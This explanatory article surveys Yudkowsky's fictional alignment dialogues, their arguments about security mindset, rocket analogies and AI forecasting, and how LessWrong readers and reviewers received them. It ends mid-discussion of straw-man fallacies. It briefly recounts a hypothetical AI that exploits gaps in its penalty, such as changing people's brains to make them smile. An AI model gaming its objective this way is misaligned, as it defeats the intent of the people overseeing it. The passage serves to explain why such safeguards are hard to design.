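# How readers have received the fictional dialogues in MIRI's alignment writing

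## What are these dialogues, and who responded to them?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, has written about these dangers for more than twenty years, in essays, papers and fiction. Since November 2017, some of his best-known explanations have been fictional dialogues, conversations between invented speakers that he uses to explain or argue for his own views. Usually one speaker understands the problem and the other does not. Some readers have praised the dialogues as good teaching, while others have complained that Yudkowsky wins his arguments against people he made up.

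According to MIRI, Yudkowsky founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had come to think that the alignment problem, getting such a system to act on human values, would be hard in its own right. MIRI worked mostly on the problem's mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018, grew pessimistic about its research around 2020, and since 2023 has put much of its effort into addressing the public and policymakers. It now holds that superintelligence would by default cause human extinction, and it wants AI development to stop.

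Most of the responses to the dialogues appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well, which Yudkowsky started in 2009 and seeded with his own essays. Members vote on posts and comments, and the votes of members with high scores count for more. According to LessWrong's FAQ, an upvote means "I want to see more of this". Each week the moderators curate about three posts that they find especially well written or important, and email them to subscribers, who numbered over 30,000 in January 2025. Each winter, members reassess posts that are at least a year old in an annual review, which LessWrong likens to peer review. LessWrong asks reviewers whether a post helped them think better.

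### The dialogues in order

LessWrong's page *Dialogue (format)* defines the genre as an invented conversation about a real subject. The dates, reading times, scores and comment counts below come from that page, except in the row for the book. The expert voice is the speaker who states Yudkowsky's view, and the skeptic voice is the one who doubts or misunderstands it.

| Work | Date | Length | Expert voice | Skeptic voice | Points | Comments |
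|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" | 25 Nov 2017 | 29 min | Coral | Amber | 140 | 25 |
| "Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve" | 26 Nov 2017 | 20 min | Coral | Amber | 106 | 49 |
| "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | 4 Oct 2018 | 15 min | Beth | Alfonso | 247 | 44 |
| "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" | 1 Dec 2021 | 65 min | "Eliezer" | Humbali and others | 160 | 151 |
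| Parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sept 2025 | chapter openings in a 272-page book | varies | varies | – | – |
| "On Fleshling Safety" | 26 Oct 2025 | 79 min, about 23,000 words | Klurl | Trapaucius | 258 | 50 |

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a conversation at a conference hotel between Amber, a philanthropist who would like a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who explains why secure software is so hard to write. Coral mainly distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one, from security mindset, which means guarding against errors in one's own assumptions and looking for designs that need few assumptions. Yudkowsky wants people who build advanced AI to have security mindset. Coral openly voices his opinions, and at one point she steps out of character to report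 what "the author of this dialogue" once told somebody about AI systems that improve themselves overnight.

The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), came out a day later. Amber returns to ask how much security mindset matters to a project building something entirely new, which might come under "adverse optimization pressures". She does not say she is thinking of an AI project, though most of the original readers must have realized it.

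"The Rocket Alignment Problem" is set in a world where engineers can build aircraft but scientists have not yet discovered calculus or the laws of motion. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, also abbreviated MIRI. Alfonso cannot see what her calculations about cannonballs have to do with reaching the Moon. Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue to answer outsiders who had been asking the real MIRI much the same thing about its abstract mathematics.

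Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is the first of these dialogues to use real people as characters. It criticizes forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive that compare computing power with quantities from biology, especially the long report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The dialogue opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec announcing his forecast. After one speech, his label changes to "Imaginary Moravec". A note explains that the Eliezer who answers him is also invented, since the real one was eight years old at the time. The expert in this dialogue does most of the doubting and the other speakers make the confident claims, so "skeptic" must mean someone who doubts Yudkowsky's view, not someone who is cautious by temperament.

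*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, is a book for the general public, mostly in ordinary prose. It belongs in the list because of its parables. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh* in the *Spectator*, observed that every chapter opens with one. In one parable, the gods of the various species compete for dominion, and an obscure ape god claims early on to have won. Another is about bird-like aliens who care intensely about the number of stones in their nests. The parables are much shorter than the dialogues and not all of them are conversations, but they also have a character who sees what is coming and others who do not.

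"On Fleshling Safety" followed a month after the book. In it, two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the primitive "fleshlings" on a distant planet could ever become dangerous, and whether they would obey. The robots' names play on those of two robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. In the preface, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat the piece as nonfiction inside a fictional frame. He said in the comments that he had written it for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) who believe that training an AI to behave well gives it a reason to want what its trainers want. He had little hope of persuading that idea's leading proponents, but thought he might reach the people who listen to them.

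The genre is older than the alignment pieces. LessWrong's page for it lists six dialogues by Yudkowsky from 2008 alone, mostly on ethics, personal identity and the nature of mathematics. His Harry Potter novel, which teaches rationality through its plot, also came before the dialogues between Coral and Amber. Other forum members have written dialogues about alignment too, and a 2023 one by Zack M. Davis has a higher score (271) than any in the table.

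### How Socratic are they?

People often call this kind of writing Socratic. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates meets someone who is sure he knows what courage or piety is, asks for a definition, and keeps asking questions until the answers contradict each other. Socrates claims to know nothing, and several of the dialogues end without an answer.

In the security-mindset pair and the rocket dialogue, the roles are mostly reversed, with Amber and Alfonso asking questions and Coral and Beth explaining. Many of Amber's turns are a sentence or two long, while Coral's run to several paragraphs. There are still some Socratic moments. When Amber proposes hiding an encrypted password file in one place and its key in another, Coral asks why she shouldn't use seven keys in seven places. Amber admits that this sounds silly but can't say why. Socrates might have left her to work it out, but Coral immediately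 explains that an attacker who can get the first two keys can probably get the seventh in the same way.

"On Fleshling Safety" is closer to the classical model. Trapaucius announces that the fleshlings could not possibly build a nuclear weapon in the time available, and Klurl asks which law of physics would prevent it. Trapaucius then offers one proof of impossibility after another, and Klurl refutes each one. But Klurl has views of his own from the start, and the events of the story prove him right.

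People have long distrusted the dialogue form. In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Salviati argues for Copernicus and Simplicio defends Aristotle. Galileo said he had named Simplicio after an ancient commentator, but Italian readers could hear "simpleton" in the name, and Galileo gave the character an argument that Pope Urban VIII was fond of. The narrator of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) warns at the start that a writer who presents a finished system as a conversation, hoping to sound less stiff than an author addressing a reader, may end up with something worse, the image of "Pedagogue and Pupil". He thought dialogue best suited to questions on which reasonable people can differ, whereas Yudkowsky mostly uses it for questions to which he thinks he knows the answer.

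### The readers

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the first security-mindset dialogue, which the moderators curated, drew a small and fairly expert discussion of 25 comments by 20 people. The highest-scoring comment was by daozaich, a former security consultant and researcher, who explained the flaws in ordinary password logins and sketched a better protocol. The second-highest was by John Maxwell, who had recently taken a university course in computer security and disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether security mindset can be taught. Several years later, another member posted a correction to the character Coral's account of the operating system OpenBSD on behalf of a friend who knew the system well and had seen the dialogue only because somebody showed it to him.

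The 2021 dialogue had six times as many comments, many from people who work on the question. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written a good deal on AI forecasting, wrote the top comment, which scored 134, nearly as high as the dialogue. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, also commented. A published reply on behalf of the forecast's defenders followed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky's essay set off a series of arguments, counterarguments and further long essays, including Alexander's own.

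The book reached people who had never used the forum. Ball, a journalist, compared its parables to "a school play about road safety". I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a blog about technical writing, called the stories fun and guessed that they account for the book's popularity. Huntington (2026), a physician reviewing it for the journal *Family Medicine*, noted the fables and found the tone "not shrill". Clara Collier was much more critical in *More Was Possible* (2025). She is an insider who calls herself a rationalist (the usual name for someone in the community around LessWrong) and worries about superintelligent AI. She said she could not begin to guess whether the book would convince the newcomers it was written for.

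Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to read a dialogue, usually to the end, and then to write about it. Readers who gave up after a page leave no comments, although their reactions would be the most useful for judging whether the form works. The comments may also lean towards criticism, since satisfied readers can simply upvote.

LessWrong is also an unusually friendly place for Yudkowsky. Alexander joked, in a passage that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, that Yudkowsky founded the site for Yudkowsky fans who wanted to discuss Yudkowsky's ideas. Many members accepted his premises about AI long before they read the dialogues. One reader who liked the rocket dialogue said that he had already known everything in it, and wondered what it did for people who didn't already agree. When it came up in the annual review, another member pointed out that the most useful reviews would come from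 people who had not understood MIRI's work, or had not been convinced by it, before they read the piece, but few such people responded. Praise from the forum is therefore weak evidence that a dialogue can teach someone new to the ideas, while criticism deserves more weight because it comes from readers who were disposed to like what they read.

Scores are even harder to interpret. A member may upvote a dialogue because it is funny or because the comments are good, without having learned anything from it. Votes also carry different weights, so 258 points does not mean 258 people. The annual review should be a better guide, since reviewers judge a post's usefulness after a year or more, but there are few reviews of these dialogues. The review began with posts from 2018, so the two security-mindset dialogues, published five weeks too early, were not eligible. The rocket dialogue has two reviews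 and the forecasting dialogue has one. "On Fleshling Safety" does not become eligible until the winter of 2026–27.

Nobody has tested readers before and after they read any of these works, for instance by asking programmers to criticise a design after half of them had read Coral and Amber, and comparing the results. Claims that a dialogue changed how somebody thinks rest on that person's own report, sometimes made years later, and readers are not good judges of what they have learned. The comments are much better evidence about the arguments than about the effect on readers. If a security consultant shows that Coral has a technical point wrong, or a forecaster shows that "Eliezer" has misdescribed a forecast, the objection can be judged on its merits, however few people commented and however they came to be reading.

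## How do the security-mindset and rocket dialogues make their case?

Both arguments grew out of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University in May 2016. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he tells people who want to work on alignment to treat it "like a cryptographic rocket probe". He thought alignment was like cryptography because an AI that has gone wrong may look for ways around its safeguards, and like launching a space probe because the builders may get only one try. In the later dialogues, Coral and Amber discuss the cryptography comparison, while Beth and Alfonso discuss the rocket comparison.

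### Rare inputs and directed searches

Amber opens the first MIRI dialogue with a fair question. Programmers already have to stop their systems from crashing, so why should security be a separate subject? Coral answers with arithmetic. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, at a time. That allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer didn't intend. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet the chance that a random input is bad is only one in 10²³⁰⁰.

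Coral imagines a computer receiving a billion inputs every second. If it had run since the Big Bang, it would have processed fewer than 10²⁷ inputs, and the chance that even one was bad would be less than one in 10²²⁷³. More hardware would barely help, since a trillion such computers would lower the exponent by only 12. As long as the inputs are unrelated to where the flaws are, neither ordinary use nor random testing will realistically find one.

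An attacker who understands the program doesn't need to try inputs at random. Coral gives no example of a directed search, but suppose that exactly one 1,000-byte input unlocks the program, and that the program checks the input one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker can tell how far the check got by timing it precisely. He tries the 256 possible values of the first byte until the check takes slightly longer, keeps that value, and moves on to the second byte. He needs at most 256,000 tries, which take about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion a second. A random input is even less likely to find this flaw than the one in Coral's example, where there are 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs instead of one.

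Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces an adversary who may be smarter. Coral calls this almost right. She thinks the problem is that something is selecting for the rare inputs that cause trouble, and it matters little who or what. Yudkowsky needs this correction to apply the argument to AI, because an AI project may have no human enemy. In the Stanford talk he imagined programmers who build an AI to make people smile. The AI works out that heroin would achieve this, so they add a penalty for giving people drugs. Later, when it is smarter, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. The AI finds this gap because it is searching hard for ways to make people smile, without any ill will toward them.

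### The password file

Coral's main example is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the file, so he or she puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. A programmer with security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read it. The protective code may have bugs, particularly if it seldom runs, or an attacker may be able to get data off the disk without going through that code. Coral wants a computer that can check passwords without storing them.

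Amber thinks Coral means encrypting the file. Coral points out that the computer would have to decrypt the file to check a password, so it would have to keep the key somewhere, and an attacker could steal that too. Amber replies that the attacker would then have to steal two things, which is harder than stealing one, especially if the programmers write separate code to hide each. Many readers who have never worked in security would probably agree with her.

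Coral's alternative is a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The computer stores only the hash of each password. When a user logs in, it hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file can't log in by typing in a hash, because the computer will hash it again and get something that doesn't match.

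Amber finds this clever but can't see how it differs in kind from her own idea. Coral brings up the seven keys only after this. To see the problem with them, using invented numbers, suppose an attacker had one chance in ten of finding each key, and each hiding place were a separate puzzle. Seven keys would cut his chance to one in ten million. But suppose he also has one chance in twenty of finding a bug that lets him read the whole disk. That bug would give him all the keys at once, so his chance of success is at least one in twenty, however many keys there are. Adding keys may even raise his chance, because each hiding place needs more code, which might contain the bug.

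With Amber's scheme, the computer must be able to recover every password, because it does so whenever somebody logs in. An attacker only has to trick it into using an ability its designers built in. Hashing removes that ability, and the designers no longer have to assume that nobody will ever read the disk. Amber suggests the better defense makes the system simpler, but Coral corrects her again, saying it makes the *reasoning* about the system simpler.

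Coral accepts that the hash relies on some assumptions. Somebody might discover how to reverse it, and a user might choose the password "password", which an attacker can guess, hash and look for in the stolen file. She would still try to keep attackers away from the file, and she would add salt, random data mixed into each password before hashing, so that an attacker has to work on each password separately. But she treats these as backups to one defense that ought to hold by itself. She compares the alternative to an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another in the hope that at least one is good. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would break the result in an afternoon.

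Security specialists have since faulted some of Coral's technical details, but the password example doesn't depend on them to show that removing an assumption can do more good than adding obstacles. Coral also claims that the two approaches come from different mental skills, and that many ordinary paranoids will never acquire the deeper one. The example does little to support this. Amber objects more than once that the difference seems to her to be one of degree, and that Coral just has better ideas. Coral concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy.

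### The same idea outside the password file

Coral's other examples follow a similar pattern. Airlines and other companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military sites in Iraq. Somebody clever enough might have foreseen this attack, but Coral prefers a programmer who wouldn't need to, because she would notice she was assuming the replies went nowhere and change the system so that it didn't matter where they went.

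When Coral steps out of character to talk about AI, she recommends the same thing. Yudkowsky had been discussing how to measure a growing AI's rate of improvement, so that it couldn't make large gains overnight while the programmers slept. The person he was talking to thought such fast gains were unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. If the system suspends itself after improving by more than a set amount and waits for a programmer to check what happened, it doesn't matter whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. For the same reason, he wanted an AI to use a new ability only after its operator had approved it, since otherwise the operator has to be awake and quick enough to forbid the bad ones.

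Amber asks how somebody could learn to think like this. Coral suggests an exercise, though she expects it to fail. The designer should write down why the system is safe, as a list of plain facts, and then ask whether she believes each one. Amber starts with "the login system works to keep out attackers". Coral objects that this only restates what Amber hopes will happen. With prompting, Amber says that a password is too hard to guess, and then that it has high enough entropy (a measure of unpredictability), but "too hard" and "enough" still depend on what she wants. When Amber gives up, Coral supplies the answer she had in mind, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

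Coral's figures fit together, though she doesn't do the sums. Fifty bits means about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a given one about once in 1,100 attacks. She justifies the limit of a trillion with smaller beliefs: the system refuses guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, and 2.6 million times 300,000 is 780 billion, just under the limit. Anybody who doubts the conclusion can say which number is wrong. Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for AI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with statements about what kinds of system a given training process can produce.

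### Mr. Topaz's drones

In MIRI's sequel, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a working prototype. When Amber asked its head, Mr. Topaz, whether somebody might fool the drones into giving money away, he told her that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone.

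Amber's description is enough for Coral to conclude that Topaz lacks even ordinary paranoia, because he is imagining how the drones will behave if everything goes to plan and apparently hasn't imagined anything else. She allows that Amber may have misrepresented him, but if not, she thinks the project is hopeless.

Amber spends the rest of the conversation looking for an easier solution. Her investors could appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness, but Coral thinks an outsider would have to win an argument over every precaution and would soon run out of goodwill. They could fund a rival company, but people who lack security mindset can't tell who has it, and would probably choose another Topaz. As evidence, Coral mentions well-funded websites that accept "Password1!" and reject a long, random string of ordinary words. They could build a secure version in a hurry, but Coral expects it to take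 at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less. She doesn't expect better tools to close the gap either, since any method that speeds up careful work can be stripped down to speed up careless work even more.

The drone company stands in for an AI project. Topaz is tired of newspaper stories about armies of evil drones and worries more about his competitors than about his own product. Amber asks Coral to talk to him gently and avoid examples that sound far-fetched.

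When Coral calls the project hopeless, Amber replies that even raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral objects that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On such a curve, a given amount of effort multiplies the *odds* of success by some factor rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and guesses that polite advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. Rounded to one decimal place, she says, his chance of success would still be 0.0%.

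A probability equals the odds in favor divided by one plus those odds. A project with a 15% chance of success has odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. Doubling the odds gives 0.353, and 0.353 divided by 1.353 is 26%. The table shows how doubling the odds changes other starting probabilities.

| Chance at the start | Odds doubled | Odds multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (1,000,000 to 1 against) | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
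| 1% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 26% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Going from a million to one against to Amber's 10% would take about seventeen doublings of the odds. Coral advises looking for a project that already has a 15% chance, and then for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%, which would multiply the odds by about 2.4 or 23.

The mathematics is sound, but nobody can use it to work out which row of the table they are in. Coral bases her estimate of a million to one on a secondhand report of one remark by Topaz, and if his real chance were 5%, Amber's plan to send him advice would look sensible. The curve also doesn't show that small gains are worthless. Going from 0.0001% to 0.0005% adds four chances in a million, which might be worth having if enough people's livelihoods depended on it and nothing better were available. Coral's case for giving up on Topaz therefore depends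 on having something better to do, and when Amber asks what that is, Coral says she doesn't know.

### The cannonball

The MIRI dialogue about rockets is set in a world where people still think the Sun goes round the Earth. Alfonso has read that somebody may use "spaceplanes" to attack cities, or that evil spirits may possess the spaceplanes, and he assumes Beth's institute works on problems like these. Beth instead worries that if somebody points a rocket at the Moon and launches it, it won't get there.

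Unlike Beth, the reader knows why. The Apollo spacecraft took about three days to reach the Moon, and in that time the Moon moves about 265,000 kilometers, more than two-thirds of its distance from the Earth. Gravity also bends the rocket's path the whole way. Alfonso suggests aiming at where the Moon will be, which accounts for the Moon's motion but not for gravity. Then he suggests steering fins, so that the pilot can keep the Moon in view and correct the course. Beth suspects that fins may stop working at great heights. They would, because fins work by pushing against air, but she puts off explaining when Alfonso asks her why.

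In her own research, she is trying to work out how fast and at what angle an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle the Earth forever, if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no atmosphere. Isaac Newton used a similar thought experiment, and his physics gives the answer. A ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 meters in the first second. Because the Earth is round, its surface also drops by about 4.9 meters over 7.9 kilometers. A ball traveling at 7.9 kilometers a second therefore keeps falling without getting nearer to the ground. People who can't solve this problem certainly can't plot a course to the Moon, even though, as Alfonso keeps pointing out, no rocket will ever leave from such a cannon.

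Alfonso also wonders why the institute pays people to add up tiny vectors (arrows that represent movements). He pictures a pilot in trouble because he can't add them up fast enough. Beth's colleagues know how a rocket accelerates but can't yet work out from that where it will be. Readers will recognize the missing method as calculus. Beth explains that without this mathematics nobody can describe a curved path precisely, so nobody can say whether a proposed path leads to the Moon.

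She puts the chance of success for present ideas at approximately zero, and says the same of any plan that merely sounds plausible, even if nobody has refuted it. A plan that experts thoroughly understand, and that seems certain to work, might get 85% in good conditions. She wants proposals precise enough for somebody else to show that they fail, because a designer with a vague one can always answer, "Oh, my rocket won't do that."

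### What the cannonball stands for

Beth never says what any of this corresponds to in AI research, but Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had spelled out most of the comparisons more than two years before the dialogue appeared. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (Soares, 2016) used the same imaginary world and cannonball, and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Some of the remaining comparisons come from the Stanford talk.

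| In the rocket dialogue | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits in spaceplanes | Popular stories in which machines turn evil |
| Pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon | Giving an AI a goal that seems obviously good |
| Steering fins | Correcting the AI as it goes, which may stop working once it is much smarter |
| Maps of the Moon's craters | Deciding what to use a powerful AI for |
| A perfect sphere with no atmosphere | Toy problems, often with unlimited computing power |
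| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" by cannon | "Good Old-Fashioned AI", which runs on formal logic |
| The cannonball, or "tiling positions" | Tiling agents |
| Tiny vectors, or "logical undiscreteness" | Logical uncertainty |

The last two rows refer to problems that MIRI was working on. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes the subject as the theory of agents that modify themselves and build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles. In the Stanford talk, he introduced it with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anybody to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee the murders. An AI that rewrites its own code ought to protect its goals in the same way. But its successor is supposed to be smarter, so the AI can't predict everything the successor will do, just as a person can't predict every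 move of a champion chess program without playing as well as the program. The AI therefore needs some general reason to trust its successor.

A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits how far an AI can rely on mathematical proof to trust its successor. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the first AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system above a certain modest strength can't prove of itself that everything it proves is true. An AI can therefore vouch for a successor only if the successor uses weaker mathematics than its own, so each generation would have to be more limited than the last. Yudkowsky called this a dumb kind of obstacle, and guessed that a textbook from 200 years in the future would contain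 a one-line way around it.

Logical uncertainty is the problem of reasoning about mathematical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. Textbook probability theory ignores this problem because it requires a perfect reasoner who gives a probability of 1 to every provable statement, however long the proof. No real computer can do this, and a program may reasonably be uncertain about the result of a long calculation until it has finished. As Soares put it, the best theories of rational agents assume that the agents know all of logic, much as the best theories in Beth's world assume that rockets move in straight lines. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, lists logical uncertainty among the main open problems, next to "Vingean reflection", the broader problem of trusting a smarter successor.

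By the time the dialogue appeared, MIRI had already made progress on the second problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves its estimates over time. The paper judges the algorithm by treating these probabilities as market prices. If the prices are good, a trader who can compute only at a reasonable speed and risk only a limited amount should not be able to make unlimited profits by betting against them.

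The rocket analogy fits logical uncertainty well, because researchers in both worlds lack a basic tool and can't state their problems properly without it. It fits tiling agents less closely. The cannonball problem is also a simplified one that experts ought to be able to solve, but otherwise the resemblance is mostly in the name, since a ball's return to the same positions involves no decision about whether to trust anything. The analogy also leaves out the danger of a failed launch, which matters a good deal in judging it as an argument.

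The dialogue seems to describe accurately what MIRI thought it was doing. Seven weeks after it came out, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) cited it as an illustration and explained that solving such problems wouldn't directly tell anybody how to build a well-aligned AI, but would clear up confusions so that later developers could see the problem properly. This doesn't establish whether the research was worth doing. By MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), technical research was no longer the organization's top priority. That summer a researcher posting as abramdemski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team that did this kind of work.

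He continued this work elsewhere. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) observe that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities, and they sketch proofs that such agents would not want to modify themselves. The proofs need strong assumptions, one of which they call "bold and unjustifiable", and they think the theory needs much more work before it can offer much practical advice. Researchers are still working on the equivalent of Beth's cannonball problem, an idealized case to understand before planning a real rocket flight.

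### What the skeptics are for

In the first dialogue, Amber makes the mistakes a reader is likely to make, such as encrypting the password file, and asks for the next piece of the explanation when Coral uses an unfamiliar term. She also keeps restating what Coral has told her in a nearly correct form, so that Coral can correct what is still wrong. At least four times, Coral tells her that she almost has it or that she hasn't put it quite right.

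Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, explained in a 2017 comment on the MIRI dialogue why he thought this worked. People often learn by hearing an explanation, trying to use it on a problem, and having a teacher correct their mistakes. Nonfiction writers find this hard to reproduce because readers rarely stop to attempt the problem. In a dialogue, readers can agree with a statement by the second character and then find out why it is false.

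Pace's example comes from the discussion of donotreply.com. Amber concludes that a truly great paranoid knows that attacks that seem absurdly unlikely are sometimes likely, which seems to sum up everything Coral has told her. But Coral replies that she isn't making a better estimate of the odds that somebody will register the domain. She doesn't know what might happen to a bounced email, and she wants a system for which she never has to find out. A reader who had agreed with Amber would realize that he was still thinking about attackers when he should have been thinking about assumptions.

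Yudkowsky had tried a more direct method at Stanford. He gave his audience fifteen seconds to think about what might go wrong with a proposed way to limit an AI's side effects, and ten seconds to do the same for a proposed off switch. Listeners who tried had to come up with their own answer, and could get it wrong or find nothing. Readers of the dialogue can let Amber do this for them. This makes it easier to keep reading, but they may never commit to an answer, and a reader who notices that Amber is usually wrong can learn to distrust whatever she says without working out why it is wrong.

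Pace's explanation is plausible, but his only evidence is that exchanges of this kind had been "incredibly useful" to him. It also applies only to readers who share Amber's mistakes. Somebody who already knows about hashing won't make her mistake about the encrypted file, but still has to read Coral's correction. The method also takes up a lot of space, because every near miss needs another correction. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, liked the dialogues but found that they became repetitive, and suggested that Yudkowsky cut each one by a third after finishing it. MrMind, also a commenter, thought the repetition was deliberate and suited people who would read the piece only once.

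The rocket dialogue can't work in the way Pace describes, at least for a reader who has understood the setting. A reader who knows about gravity won't agree with Alfonso that pointing a spaceplane at the Moon and steering is good enough, so they have no mistake to correct. Alfonso also doesn't get closer to the truth, whereas Amber does. He keeps asking how a piece of mathematics will help a pilot, and three times Beth tells him that he is assuming too direct a connection between her work and a finished rocket.

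Alfonso's role is to ask the outsiders' questions in a setting where the reader can see at once that they miss the point. In Soares's essay, an engineer asks two such questions: whether the theorists realize that nobody will fire rockets out of cannons, and what going round the Earth has to do with reaching the Moon. Alfonso, who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, asks both and many more. A reader who has wondered what tiling agents have to do with AI safety will hear him ask something very like their own question.

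## Are the skeptics caricatures?

One reader liked the beginning of the rocket dialogue but got tired after six or seven paragraphs, started skimming, and then found there were still pages to go. This reader could see why talking to people about AI might feel to Yudkowsky like a "humble and correct person" arguing forever with a "smugly incorrect" one, but didn't think the dialogue was a good format for convincing anybody.

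The comment combines complaints about length and about Alfonso, but a dialogue's length doesn't determine whether it treats its skeptic fairly. Other readers object to the expert's manner, which also has little to do with whether the skeptic's objections are good.

### Length and tone

Like Kaj Sotala, who wanted to cut the dialogues by a third, two other readers complained about length or repetition. Neither said that real people wouldn't ask the skeptic's questions. One, commenting on MIRI's first dialogue, thought it pretty good, but said they finished only about a third of Yudkowsky's articles and called them too long for people with valuable time. The other felt that the rocket dialogue stayed on the same material from start to finish, and suggested adding a scene with a dunce to show directly why it is silly to jump at the first solution. This reader also offered sympathy in case Yudkowsky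 had such conversations every week, because this one "hurt just to read".

Readers who complain of smugness disagree about which character is smug. Those who complained about the rocket dialogue found Alfonso smug and Beth humble, while those who complained about MIRI's sequel found the expert, Coral, smug. Coral calls Amber a "sweet summer child", says Mr. Topaz is only slightly more likely to produce robust software than the Moon is to turn into goat cheese, and compares his worries about competitors to a monkey's fear that other monkeys will get to the bananas first.

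John Maxwell, who had already criticized the first dialogue, wrote a long comment on the sequel. The moderators deleted the comment and later restored it. Maxwell agreed with Yudkowsky's main point and planned to give a friend one of Yudkowsky's books for Christmas. But he thought that Yudkowsky came across in this piece as the AI safety equivalent of a "militant vegan or smug atheist", and that such posts might make it harder for people like him to talk to AI researchers about safety.

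Amber objects to Coral's manner in the dialogue itself, asking her to point out Topaz's mistakes more gently than she pointed out Amber's. Coral replies that when somebody in computer security proposes a new idea, everyone tries to break it, and the proposer shouldn't be touchy. A reader who finds Coral rude is therefore raising an objection that the dialogue has already treated as answered. But Coral's reply doesn't really justify her own behavior, because security engineers attack each other's designs, while she has seen no design and mostly attacks the mental abilities of Topaz, whom she has never met.

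Nobody in the discussion had evidence about whether the tone drove any AI researchers away. Maxwell said he knew of no research on whether abrasive advocates help or harm their causes. An insider, probably Rob Bensinger, who handled communications for MIRI, replied that he had talked to Yudkowsky and others about the post beforehand and that they had thought about the risks, but he didn't say what they had concluded.

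### What makes something a straw man?

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that someone refutes instead of the real one. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) distinguished this from a subtler move, which *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarizes as misrepresenting the whole state of a debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. Philosophers now usually call this a weak man.

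*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper by Aikin and John Casey, explains the difference through invented conversations. In one, Philo reports that many people want to amend a stressful system of job interviews, and Sophia refutes a straw man by answering that completely abandoning the system would be a mistake. In another, Serenity gives several reasons for eating local food. Archer refutes the one about saving fuel and dismisses the whole movement. He may be right about the fuel, but he has refuted only a weak man. The paper also describes a "hollow man", a silly position that the arguer makes up and attributes to some vague group of opponents.

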